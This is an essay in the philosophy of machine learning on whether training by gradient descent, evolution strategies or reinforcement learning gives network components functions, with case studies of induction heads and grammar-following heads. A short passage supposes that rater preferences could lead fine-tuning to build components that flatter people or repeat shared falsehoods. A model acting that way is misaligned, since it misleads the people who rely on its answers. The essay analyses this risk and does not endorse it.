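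AdamW adapts its step sizes by dividing the average slope by the typical size of recent slopes. As Wang and Aitchison explain, the size of a step therefore depends mainly on the learning rate rather than the slope's steepness. Steps are also larger when recent slopes agree. Suppose a weight has a slope of −1 in one step out of a hundred and zero in the rest. Under plain gradient descent, its average pull is 0.01. If AdamW's averages cover many such occurrences, the typical size, calculated as a root mean square, is 0.1, and the pull becomes 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. A rare but consistent use of the weight can then resist weight decay ten times as strongly. This advantage shrinks if the weight also affects other texts inconsistently, because the slopes from those texts increase the typical size without adding to the average.

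So the size of an update is a bad measure of how useful a weight is. The path sum avoids this problem because it multiplies the movement by the actual slope of the loss. The argument about decay still holds because a weight with no effect on any text has an average slope of zero, and AdamW applies decay separately.

Training computes each slope on a small batch of text instead of the whole training set, so the slopes are noisy. A batch may push a weight in a direction that raises the loss on the rest of the data, so some movements have nothing to do with the weight's usefulness. A claim that a weight is there because it lowers the loss must therefore be about the average over many steps.

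But noise also helps with the difficulty that a useful part can have no slope. In the same example without decay, random errors in the slope with a typical size of 1 make the weight wander around its best value, usually within about 0.23 of it, while the loss keeps pulling it back. If the problem the weight helps solve vanished but the errors remained, the weight would drift, typically by about 1 after 100 steps. So a vestige can last forever only if it has no effect on any text. One that still affects the outputs, but helps and hurts equally often, will wear away even without decay.

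## Whether training counts as selection

The loop between a weight and the loss satisfies Wright's formula. The selected-effects theory also requires that selection kept a part over alternatives. Training usually produces a single network, and the update rule never compares it with another.

### Selection without offspring

Garson's generalized version of the theory, published in 2017, still requires selection but not offspring. It defines a part's function as the activity that led to the part's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Retention is differential when some members of the population last longer than others, and the activity must cause that difference.

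Antibodies are the case closest to ordinary evolution. The body makes immune cells with a huge variety of antibodies, and a cell multiplies over a period of days when its antibody binds to an invader. The many copies of that cell exist because of what its antibody did. Learning by trial and error is less like evolution. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses the lever more often, and it gives up habits that bring no reward. Millikan treated this as a kind of reproduction, in which earlier behavior gives rise to later behavior of the same sort.

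Copying is harder to find in the connections between neurons. Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat among edible red objects and inedible blue ones. One neuron tends to respond to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat feed. Because the rat gets food only from the red objects, its brain keeps the first connection, or synapse, and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse then has the function of causing feeding, because that effect led the brain to keep it.

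Neither synapse had offspring. A synapse might get nourishment for its neuron and so help the neuron form more synapses, but Garson and Papineau don't think the new synapses would be its descendants. Similarly, a woman may enjoy her first child so much that she has a second, but the second is not a copy of the first.

Kingsbury objected in 2008 that a process without reproduction merely sorts things. Someone who considers two hypotheses and discards one has not made the other reproduce. Garson and Papineau reply that differential reproduction gives a part a function because it explains the part's presence by an effect and sets a standard that the part can later fail to meet. Differential persistence does both too, so they think it arbitrary to require reproduction.

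This argument works for functions even if Kingsbury is right about the word "selection". In evolution, reproduction lets small improvements accumulate over generations, whereas the rat's brain favored one of two synapses it already had. Gradient descent accumulates improvements without reproduction because it alters the parts it keeps.

If selection doesn't require reproduction, some odd cases count as selection. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, so resisting the waves would seem to be their function. Garson answers that selection must take place within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. A hard rock would last just as long if the soft ones weren't there, so the rocks are not a population. Two synapses are a population if they compete for something that both need.

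The same condition excludes the neuron that keeps its weights unchanged by always outputting zero. Like the hard rock, it doesn't last at its neighbors' expense.

### Rivals inside one network

The case against counting gradient descent as selection is that selection acts on variants that already exist. Backpropagation computes a direction of change from a single network. Nobody builds the slightly different networks that the gradient describes, so there are no variants to select from.

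That is right about whole networks, but functions belong to parts, and a network contains many similar parts from the start. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Before training, they have the same form but differ in their place in the network and their random weights, so some happen to be slightly better suited to a given job. If training strengthens these and lets others weaken or come to do something else, the heads are in much the same position as the rat's synapses.

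They are a population only if one head's success affects another's prospects. The following calculation, with made-up numbers, shows how it could. Suppose circuits A and B can each supply something that is missing from the network's output. Each is a chain of two equal weights, a and a in A, b and b in B, and its output is their product. A's output counts double. The loss is ½E², where E is the remaining error:

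E = 1 − 2a² − b²

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies the weights by

A: 1 + 0.1 × (2E − 0.1)

B: 1 + 0.1 × (E − 0.1)

B's weights hold steady when the error E is 0.1, and A's when E is 0.05. On its own, B grows until it has reduced E to 0.1, then holds steady. If A is also present, A keeps growing when E is 0.1 and reduces it to 0.05. B's weights then shrink by 0.5% a step, halving about every 138 steps. Similarly, when two species live on the same food, the one that survives on less can starve out the other.

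B disappears because A does the job better, and B would have survived without A. This meets Garson's condition, so A has its function by selection as well as by feedback.

The result depends on how the weights are arranged. If each circuit were a single weight, with A still counting double, both would survive, at about 0.39 and 0.20, and share the work. This is because the pull on a single weight doesn't fade as the weight gets smaller, whereas the pull on each weight in a chain depends on the size of the other. Some components may also have no rival for their job. For these, training provides feedback without selection, and a philosopher who holds that functions require selection has to deny that they have functions. Training can therefore count as selection for some components but not for others.

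### Mutation that follows the gradient

Another argument starts from a process that looks much more like evolution. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analyzed a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight and then checks the loss. If the loss has not risen, the procedure keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights. They proved that for small mutations the average movement of a weight is

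−(βσ²/2) × slope

where σ is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Any single run also has random noise. Their simulations showed the same correspondence for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

It is easy to check this for one weight. Let the slope be 0.5 and β be 10, and let the mutation be +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. The downward mutation lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. The upward one raises the loss by 0.005, and the procedure keeps it with probability e^(−0.05), or 0.951. The average move is

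½ × (−0.01) + ½ × 0.951 × 0.01 ≈ −0.00024

and the formula gives −0.00025.

If mutating and testing can give parts functions, and gradient descent follows the same path on average, it seems strange to deny that the parts gradient descent produces have functions. A strict selectionist can reply that functions depend on causes, not paths. If someone laid out Sober's balls by hand in the order the toy leaves them, nothing would have selected for smallness. But in both training procedures, the weight moves as it does because of how the movement affects the loss. Mutating and testing measures this effect by trial, while backpropagation calculates it. The strict selectionist needs a reason why this difference matters to function, beyond the fact that one direction is computed.

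However, the correspondence doesn't show that a network's parts compete, because the procedure changes all the weights together and tests the result as a whole. Whitelam and colleagues also stress that the procedure works on a single network, without a population.

### Thirty offspring and no survivors

Some researchers now train language models with evolution strategies, a method that uses real populations. It makes many randomly altered copies of a model, scores each copy and uses the scores to update the original. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied the method to all the weights of models with billions of parameters. According to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), it has proved competitive with reinforcement learning in fine-tuning with populations of 30, although researchers had long assumed that it needed thousands. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that pre-training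 does require large populations.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, noticed something odd about these populations. In one experiment they trained a model with about 7 billion weights to solve small sudoku puzzles. In each of 500 rounds they made 30 offspring by adding random noise to every weight of the parent, and tested each offspring on 800 puzzles. They converted its score into Z, the number of standard deviations by which it was above or below the offspring's average. Then they updated the parent's weights:

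change in weights = α × average of (Z × ε)

where ε is the offspring's random noise before they scaled it down by σ. They set α to 0.0005 and σ to 0.001. Partway through training, nearly all the offspring began to score worse than their parent, round after round, yet the parent kept improving.

This looks like evolution without survival of the fittest, since the procedure throws away all thirty offspring. But natural selection depends on relative success. Suppose that the offspring had bred instead, each leaving 1 + 0.5 × Z descendants, so that an average one left one descendant and one that scored a standard deviation higher left 1.5. Their unequal success would then have shifted the population's average weights by

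0.001 × 0.5 × average of (Z × ε)

which is exactly the update. (The comparison breaks down for an offspring more than two standard deviations below average, which would need a negative number of descendants.) The method therefore does to one parent what selection does to the average of a population. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the parent only toward the best of the thirty, by a step of the usual size. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

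For the functions of individual parts, though, this kind of selection is poor evidence. Each offspring gets one score, and that score applies equally to the noise in every one of its weights. In a simplified model of the method, Dailey and colleagues calculate that an update moves the weights a distance α in the useful direction and

α × √((d − 1)/N)

in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of weights and N the number of offspring. With 7 billion weights and 30 offspring, the irrelevant movement is about 15,000 times the useful one. Almost everything that happens to a given weight in a given round is like a silent change in DNA that spreads because it sits inside a useful gene. Backpropagation has no population, but it computes a separate slope for each weight. So the training method that most resembles natural selection gives the least evidence, per step, about what any one part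 is for.

Scoring whole variants has an advantage when the desired behavior involves more than one output. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train models on the agreement between their answers to questions and their statements about whether they know the answers. This agreement cannot be judged from either output alone.

### Answers that compete

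In reinforcement learning, the variants are usually answers, not networks. In one common form, the model writes several answers to the same question, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. These variants exist before training sorts them. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, an answer can become more probable only if others become less probable, so answers meet Garson's population condition more clearly than heads do.

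Suppose that a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8, and that the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0. The average score is 0.2. If each answer has its own logit, the standard update changes that logit, on average, in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

This is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the right answer and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16 for the wrong one. The right answer displaces the wrong one even though it started out rarer.

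Heads take part in this contest only indirectly. Training still adjusts them by the slope, but the slope now depends on which answers won. Similarly, a rat's behaviors compete for food, and its synapses change as a result. A head that helps to produce winning answers could owe its function both to selection among answers and to feedback on its own weights. Pre-training has no such contest, because the text supplies the right token and the model doesn't try out its own guesses.

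### Selected for tracking what?

Philosophers have argued about selection in language models mainly because of teleosemantics, a family of theories on which an internal state is about whatever it has the function of carrying information about. If functions require a history of selection, that history also decides whether anything inside a language model is about the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* holds that training satisfies the requirement. The fullest defense of a similar view is by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. Their main argument has four premises:

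1. A state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.
2. People who deal with the world write the training text, so a model's states carry information about the world indirectly, as most people's beliefs about enriched uranium do.
3. Fine-tuning favors accurate answers, and which answers are accurate depends on how the world is.
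4. Some states persist through fine-tuning because the information they carry helps the model to answer accurately.

They conclude that those states are about the world. More tentatively, they think pre-training may sometimes be enough. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking the position helps predict the next move.

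Their case relies on fine-tuning more than some readers find plausible. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure and is unlikely to decide whether a model's states have meaning, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states that are about something. The reply is fair, but the fourth premise has another weakness. Fine-tuning is short, and weight decay often takes tens of thousands of steps to erode a weight, so many states would persist through fine-tuning even if they did nothing for accuracy. To support the premise, someone would have to show that the reward for accuracy strengthened a state or would have restored it after damage. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning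 two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, accepts the teleosemantic requirements for the sake of argument but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that these theories require a history of selection, and that current language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting that requirement. It infers that a pre-trained model's features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them toward the beliefs that people express in texts and in their annotations of a model's outputs.

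Suppose the people who rate a model's answers all believe, falsely, that goldfish forget everything within a few seconds. They give the false answer a high score, and training strengthens whatever produces it. So when people's opinions determine the score, the third premise is wrong and the ICML paper is right. But raters don't always determine the score. A program can run the code that a model has written and check whether it works. In their 2026 summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models whose training depends on whether an action brings about the intended result. Such training doesn't reward a false belief just because people share it, and the argument for states that track the world is much stronger.

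Even when people agree that a state was selected, they can disagree about what it is about. The rat's synapse is about edible things on the usual version of teleosemantics and about red things on Neander's. But many claims about components don't depend on this dispute. If an induction head is for continuing patterns in text, training could have selected it for that whether or not any of the model's states are about anything beyond text.

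### Borrowed purposes

Another view is that components have functions only as machine parts do. Engineers choose the loss for their own ends, and a component is there because it lowers that loss. Any function it has would then come from the engineers, as a watch spring's function comes from the watchmaker. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that language models arguably undergo selection at least as much as other artifacts do, because their makers choose among designs. One reader of their summary compared a model to an industrial controller whose settings an engineer adjusts, because a person judges the success of both.

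*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes Nicholas Shea's theory of representation as allowing functions to arise through learning, design and stabilization, as well as through evolution. We can still ask which of these explains a particular component, and animal breeding is a useful comparison. Suppose a breeder of racing dogs lets only the fastest ones breed, and after many generations the dogs have larger hearts. The breeder's purpose explains why speed was the test, but not why the hearts grew. They grew because larger hearts helped the dogs run faster, and a breeder who knew nothing about hearts would have got the same result.

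The two explanations differ most clearly when a designer makes a mistake. If an engineer mistypes a minus sign so that fine-tuning rewards the worst answers, the model could end up with components that reliably make its answers worse. Nobody wanted these components, so if functions come only from designers' purposes, making answers worse is not their function. On a historical or feedback account it is, because that effect led training to build and keep them. An engineer needs this second kind of explanation to know whether the components will come back after somebody deletes them.

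An explanation of why the loss is what it is does appeal to purpose. That is harmless, because the engineers really do have purposes, and they choose the loss before training begins. After that, the updates depend on the weights, the data and the loss, not on what the engineers meant by the loss. If raters prefer flattery, fine-tuning may build components whose function is to flatter people, even if the engineers who collected the ratings wanted honest answers.

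## Recurring problems and what a component is for

Every component that training maintains lowers the loss, so to say what one of them is for, we need to know in what kind of situation it does so. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides ask a similar question about minds, and they start from adaptive problems, which are problems that recurred during a species' history and whose solution affected, however indirectly, how many offspring an animal left. Biting flies may well have been an adaptive problem for zebras, but tourists were not, because the stripes are much older than tourism.

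For a network, the situations are training examples and the loss measures the outcome. A recurring problem is then a type of example that comes up repeatedly and where a given part lowers the loss. For an induction head, the obvious candidate is text that repeats itself.

One success is not enough to build or keep a part. If a weight has a learning rate and a decay rate of 0.1, decay removes 1% of it at each step. An example with a slope of −1 that occurs once moves the weight by 0.1, and 500 steps later decay has reduced this gain to less than 0.001. If such an example occurs every ten steps with the same slope, the gains accumulate until the weight is about 1, and it stays there while the examples continue. The number of repeats a part needs depends on these settings and on the size of the slopes. A handful is sometimes enough, since Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues found lasting memories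 of passages that had occurred five times or fewer.

### Frequency times slope

Most weights affect many types of text, and the pull on a weight is an average over all of them. Each type contributes its frequency multiplied by its slope. In this made-up illustration, three types of text affect one weight:

| Type | Frequency | Slope of the loss | Frequency × slope | Share of the pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
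| A | 0.9 | −1 | −0.90 | 95% |
| B | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 5% |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0% |

The net slope is −0.95, so training increases the weight. Nearly all of that slope comes from type A, and none from type C. Yet a small increase in the weight lowers the loss most on a C example, by twice as much as on an A example. Type C might be documents that were missing from the training data but that users later give the model.

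On Cummins's account, helping with C can still be a function of the weight if someone wants to explain how the model handles C. On a historical or feedback account, helping with C is a benefit rather than a function, because it played no part in setting the weight's value.

The calculation can also be used to predict how the weight would change with the data. If the slopes stayed constant, a decay rate of 0.1 would hold the weight at 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. Replacing type B with text that doesn't involve the weight would lower it only to 9, whereas replacing type A would lower it to 0.5. If engineers then fine-tuned the model on type C alone, all the pull would come from C, and helping with C would become a function of the weight. A type can also have a positive slope, in which case the weight is there despite its effect on that type.

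### Repetition and the induction head

Researchers have studied the origin of induction heads more than that of any other component. Much of this work follows *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much a model gains from having more text by comparing how well it predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarizes their results for 34 models. In every model with more than one layer, the gap rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4 after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed at the same time. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about one and a half times the probability.

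This timing suggests that the heads caused the gain, but not what in the training text caused the heads to form. Also in 2022, Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied the role of training data, using sequences of labeled images instead of text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, report that three properties of those sequences made networks rely more on examples in the current sequence than on associations stored in their weights: similar images came in clusters, images within a class varied widely, and the membership of the classes changed. Networks did well at both kinds of learning only when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary language.

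Aoyama and colleagues then trained small language models on passages of 16 tokens or fewer. No induction heads formed, and they suspect that such short passages contain too few repeats. To test repetition separately, they kept the length fixed and selected passages according to whether any pair of tokens occurred twice. More repetition led to stronger heads, and none formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair.

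In a further experiment they trained 60 models on artificial text whose word pairs followed the statistics of real text. They varied two quantities. The frequency is how often a token A comes back after an earlier A, B. The reliability is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.5, the reliability has to be about 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.01 it has to be about 0.89.

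Reliability mattered more than frequency. A head formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not when the two numbers were swapped, even though both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. At a reliability of 0.1, a head that copies B is wrong nine times out of ten, and those examples push training away from strong copying. Counting only the occasions on which a part would succeed therefore doesn't predict whether it will form.

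The boundary is also sharper than the single-weight calculation suggests. This may be because an induction head works only with an earlier head, so the pair resembles the two-weight chains in the example of competing circuits, which die out if the pull is too weak. Even without decay, a chain that starts small may grow too slowly to form before training ends. Aoyama and colleagues did not test this explanation.

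Repetition alone was not enough either. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head passed the main test, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures detected some partial copying.

### Editing the training data

Artificial text makes it easy to control what recurs, but it leaves open what builds the heads in models trained on real text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced induction heads in four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, back to particular training examples. They gave each head a prefix-matching score. To compute it, researchers show the model a random string of tokens twice and measure how much of its attention the head gives to the token that came next the first time. They then estimated each example's influence on the score:

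influence = −(slope of the example's loss) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the head's score)

Both slopes are taken with respect to the head's own weights, and H corrects for the curvature of the loss. The influence is positive if training on the example would raise the score. With a single weight and H = 1, a loss slope of −0.5 and a score slope of 2 give an influence of 1.

These are only estimates, so Chen and colleagues retrained the models with edited data. They took the examples with the highest influence, at most 10% of the total, and either cancelled their effect on the weights or added extra copies. Cancelling them delayed or weakened the heads during the period when they normally form, and copying them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen examples had little effect.

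Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive texts, such as XML files, LaTeX source, database records and strings of meaningless repeated characters. But the heads didn't depend on these texts. Models trained with and without them eventually reached similar scores, and the scores kept rising even when the researchers cancelled a random 95% of the examples during the critical period. Repetition is so common in text that no single source of it is necessary, just as no single swarm of flies was necessary for zebras to evolve stripes.

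Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 examples and write programs that generated new text with those patterns. Adding this text raised the smallest model's induction score from 0.432 to 0.485. Text with the same patterns raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, more than text with patterns drawn from the largest model's own examples did. This is good evidence that the structure of the text matters more than its subject.

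The method starts from a behavior the researcher has already chosen, so it could not have corrected the old label for head 10.7. To find out what a head is for without starting from a guess, a researcher would have to sort all of the training text by how strongly it influenced the head.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed how much repetition counted in training rather than which texts the model saw. They trained two-layer models with 3 million weights and 16 heads, and multiplied the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed sooner than at 1, the ordinary setting. Models trained at 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three. The weighting therefore affected both the number of induction heads and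 how well they continued repeated patterns.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something similar with a model of a billion weights. They named their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. They trained the model on ordinary text, including repeats, but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the tokens. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

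When continuing a repeated string of random tokens, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time after 5,000 steps, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so having less to learn from does not explain the HAPAX model's poor copying.

The repeats in the HAPAX text are much like type C. Copying them would still improve the model's predictions, but the training loss no longer includes that improvement. The loss does still include the places where A comes back and something *other* than B follows, where copying is always wrong. HAPAX therefore stops rewarding copying and also discourages it. This may explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the right token's logit, compared with two in the ordinary model. These six heads attend to the same place as an induction head but have the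 opposite effect, as head 10.7 does on repeated random text.

Some copying came back later, but at the end of training the HAPAX model's accuracy on random strings was still 66% below the ordinary model's. In a stricter version, Şahin and colleagues also left out near copies, such as "National" with and without a space before it, and final accuracy was 89% below the ordinary model's. Training on near copies had probably still encouraged some copying, although the stricter version also removed over half of all tokens from the loss.

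Together these experiments strongly support the claim that induction heads are for continuing repeated sequences. They give less support to a broader claim by Olsson and colleagues, that the heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its input. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks in which the answer has to be new, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the answer out of the examples, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

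Chen and colleagues found that speeding up or slowing down the heads moved the in-context learning score in the same direction, which seems to contradict this. But they used a version of the 500th-token measure, which Şahin and colleagues showed is dominated by copying. When Şahin and colleagues left out the tokens that copying could predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump. Chen's result therefore supports the narrow function but provides little evidence about the capitals. The tasks clearly don't require many strong induction heads. An ordinary model might still use its induction heads for them, as GPT-2 Small uses its name movers even though other heads can replace them.

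### The frog's detector

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a problem that Jerry Fodor based on this behavior. Suppose that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and vice versa. If snapping at flies helped the frog's ancestors, then snapping at small, dark, moving things helped them just as much. This history fits both descriptions, so we can't use it to determine whether the detector that triggers the snap is for flies or for small, dark, moving things. If someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the detector responds, that response is a mistake only if the detector is for flies.

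Neander replies that a frog's eyes are not sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious or belongs to the order of flies, so evolution can't have selected them for responding to either property. On her view, the detector's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. Millikan concludes that the signal means food, because food has to be there for the snapping to feed the frog. Nicholas Agar combines these two readings, while Manolo Martínez prefers to say that the signal means flies, because belonging to one natural kind explains why the other properties occur together. Karl Bergman accepts that nothing settles what the signal means and compares this to ordinary vagueness.

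Neander's and Millikan's accounts need not conflict when applied to functions rather than meanings. The frog's recurring problem is getting food, and its detector helps solve it by responding to small dark moving things. An induction head's function also includes both a problem and a means of solving it. The problem is predicting repeated text, and the head helps by attending to the token that followed the current one when it last appeared.

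A related difficulty would remain even if flies and small dark things did not always occur together. The encyclopedia describes Neander's imaginary antelopes, whose altered hemoglobin lets them take up more oxygen. They can then graze on richer pasture on higher ground, so they are healthier and have more young. Selection favored the hemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, an induction head attends to a token, raises that token's logit and lowers the loss. Papineau's answer, originally given for desires, is to pick the immediate effect at the level of analysis where the part first appears as a unit. For a head in a circuit, that would be raising the logit of the token that followed last time. This rule is sensible for networks because it gives different heads different functions, but it also makes the function depend on where the analysis stops.

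Fodor's perfect overlap is unrealistic for frogs, but researchers can create it for networks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to sort strings of brackets. Two rules gave the right answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts it only if the brackets are also properly nested. The test strings, such as "))((", had as many opening as closing brackets but were not properly nested. All the models sorted the training strings almost perfectly. On the test strings, most followed one rule or the other. Among models with two or three layers, the random starting weights could affect which rule a model followed.

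So models trained on the same problem, with the same answers, can develop different mechanisms. Looking inside the models helps, but it can mislead. Models that followed the nesting rule tended to have heads whose attention tracked violations of nesting. When Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some worked against the rule, so a head that tracks nesting may not be there to help the model apply it.

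Wang and Murfet showed that editing the data can change which rule a model learns, even when every added string fits both rules. They used a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set for a solution to work. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. The coefficient is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

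−log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

For one weight with a loss of w², halving ε shrinks the range of allowed weights to 0.707 of its width, so the coefficient is 0.5. A solution whose weights can vary more freely has a lower coefficient. Bayesian theory predicts that learning favors the lower coefficient when two solutions have the same loss. Gradient descent may do the same, but this is still a hypothesis.

They trained 100 models on each of three datasets and scored them on strings where the rules disagree. A score of 1 meant that a model always followed the nesting rule. The average was 0.310 with the original data. Adding strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting solution more delicate. The average fell to 0.004, and all 100 models counted. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 0.497.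 The researchers had expected those strings to make counting harder, but the measurements suggested that they made nesting easier.

Researchers can therefore edit a network's training data and retrain it, which nobody can do with the evolution of frogs, but this can't always settle what an existing part is for. Induction heads often formed in models that saw both XML and other kinds of repetitive text, so the original data already distinguished the two, and experiments can find out which one led training to form the heads. In the bracket task, nesting and counting gave the same answer for every training string. Retraining with "))((" labeled as wrong would show what training would have built from different data, not what it selected for the first time. In such a case, we should describe the problem no more specifically than the training examples allow. A component in one of Li's models may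 have the function of helping to sort the training strings correctly, and it may do this by checking the nesting, but nothing in its history favored nesting over counting as the right rule.

### The light bulb and the radiator

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, the philosopher Elber-Dorozko warns against another mistake, assuming that every ability had its own optimizing process. She is writing about neuroscientists who train a network on a task and then treat it as a model of how the brain does that task. In the best-known case, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognize objects, and its activity predicted about half of the variation in neurons' activity in a visual area of the monkey brain. Researchers often explain such matches by saying that training and evolution optimized for the same task.

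Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time. The scientist notices that the bulb gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain how. Both warm up when connected to electricity, so their behavior correlates. But the bulb gives off heat because somebody designed it to give off light, which is why it has a thin wire in a glass case, and a model built only for heating leaves this out.

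An ability can also be too narrow to have its own history. Telling zebras from tigers was surely useful to our ancestors, but they never learned it separately from telling zebras from everything else. A network trained only on that distinction might label anything black and white a zebra, which people can't do because they also have to deal with chessboards and crosswalks. Similarly, the fact that a language model relies on an induction head to complete XML tags doesn't show that the head is for XML. Chen and colleagues' results count against that claim, since induction heads still formed when the researchers cancelled the effect of the most influential examples, including XML files.

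Elber-Dorozko claims only that a system's history is evidence about how it works, not that history defines what the system computes. She also admits that nobody has a general rule for how broadly to describe a selection pressure, which philosophers call the grain problem. The frequency calculation depends directly on how broadly types are drawn. Almost no problem would recur if each exact text were its own type, and every component would have the same function if all text were one type.

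Examples can reasonably be treated as the same problem when the part helps with them in the same way. XML tags and repeated names belong together if the head lowers the loss on both by attending to what came next last time and copying it. Type C is a separate problem only if the weight helps with it in some other way. Elber-Dorozko similarly argues that a model of the immune system would be poor if it covered only a fixed list of germs, because responding to new germs is part of the system's function. The random strings that researchers use to measure induction heads almost certainly never occurred in training. Continuing such a string when it repeats is still the head's function, just as matching a new shade of green is still the function of the color-changing mechanism in Millikan's chameleon.

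## What training histories show: side effects, leftovers and new uses

Retraining a model on edited data can reveal what a part is for, but most researchers work only with finished models. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, calls this "interpretability creationism" in her 2023 essay of the same name in The Gradient. She compares it to an old European belief that it was an honor for a bird to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest and feed the guest. Without knowing how the cuckoo's behavior had evolved, people could not easily see that the cuckoo was exploiting the other bird.

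Saphra thinks researchers who look only at the final model can mistake a vestige or a side effect for something the model needs. In a September 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. The classifiers got better when researchers prevented such neurons from forming, even though the neurons look essential.

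In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra points out that a vestige can become entangled with the rest of the network, which can make it seem important under ablation. Suppose an old head always adds 3 to some logit, and a later part subtracts 3 whatever the head does. Their effects cancel, but removing the head lowers the logit by 3. Ablation can also make a part seem unimportant even though the model could not have reached its final state without it. Saphra compares such a part to webbing, which an animal may need for gliding before its descendants can evolve wings.

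Saphra grants that some questions can be answered without a model's training history. The finished model is enough to establish that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that some information is still available in a layer. Even ancient people, she writes, could tell that "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". As the joke about brains shows, people can be wrong about an organ's purpose even when it seems obvious to them. Saphra also thinks that causal claims need experiments, and that watching a model train is not enough to support them.

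### Heads that follow grammar

Saphra's main test case is BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's heads attend from a word to other words that are grammatically related to it. In a sentence about a bird that builds nests, one head links "builds" to its subject, "bird", and another links it to its object, "nests". Saphra and her colleagues call this syntactic attention structure.

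Studies of fully trained models gave conflicting evidence about whether attention heads that follow grammar help a model perform well. Removing these heads hurt performance more than removing others. But *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 BERT models that had started from different random weights, and found that models whose heads followed grammar more closely were no better at grammar or at predicting words.

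They then trained BERT themselves and measured how often the best head for each grammatical relation picked out the right word. This score rose sharply about 20,000 steps into training, while the loss fell steeply. Immediately afterwards, the model got much better at a grammar test that requires it to prefer sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

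To find out whether the grammar depended on the heads, they changed what training rewarded:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

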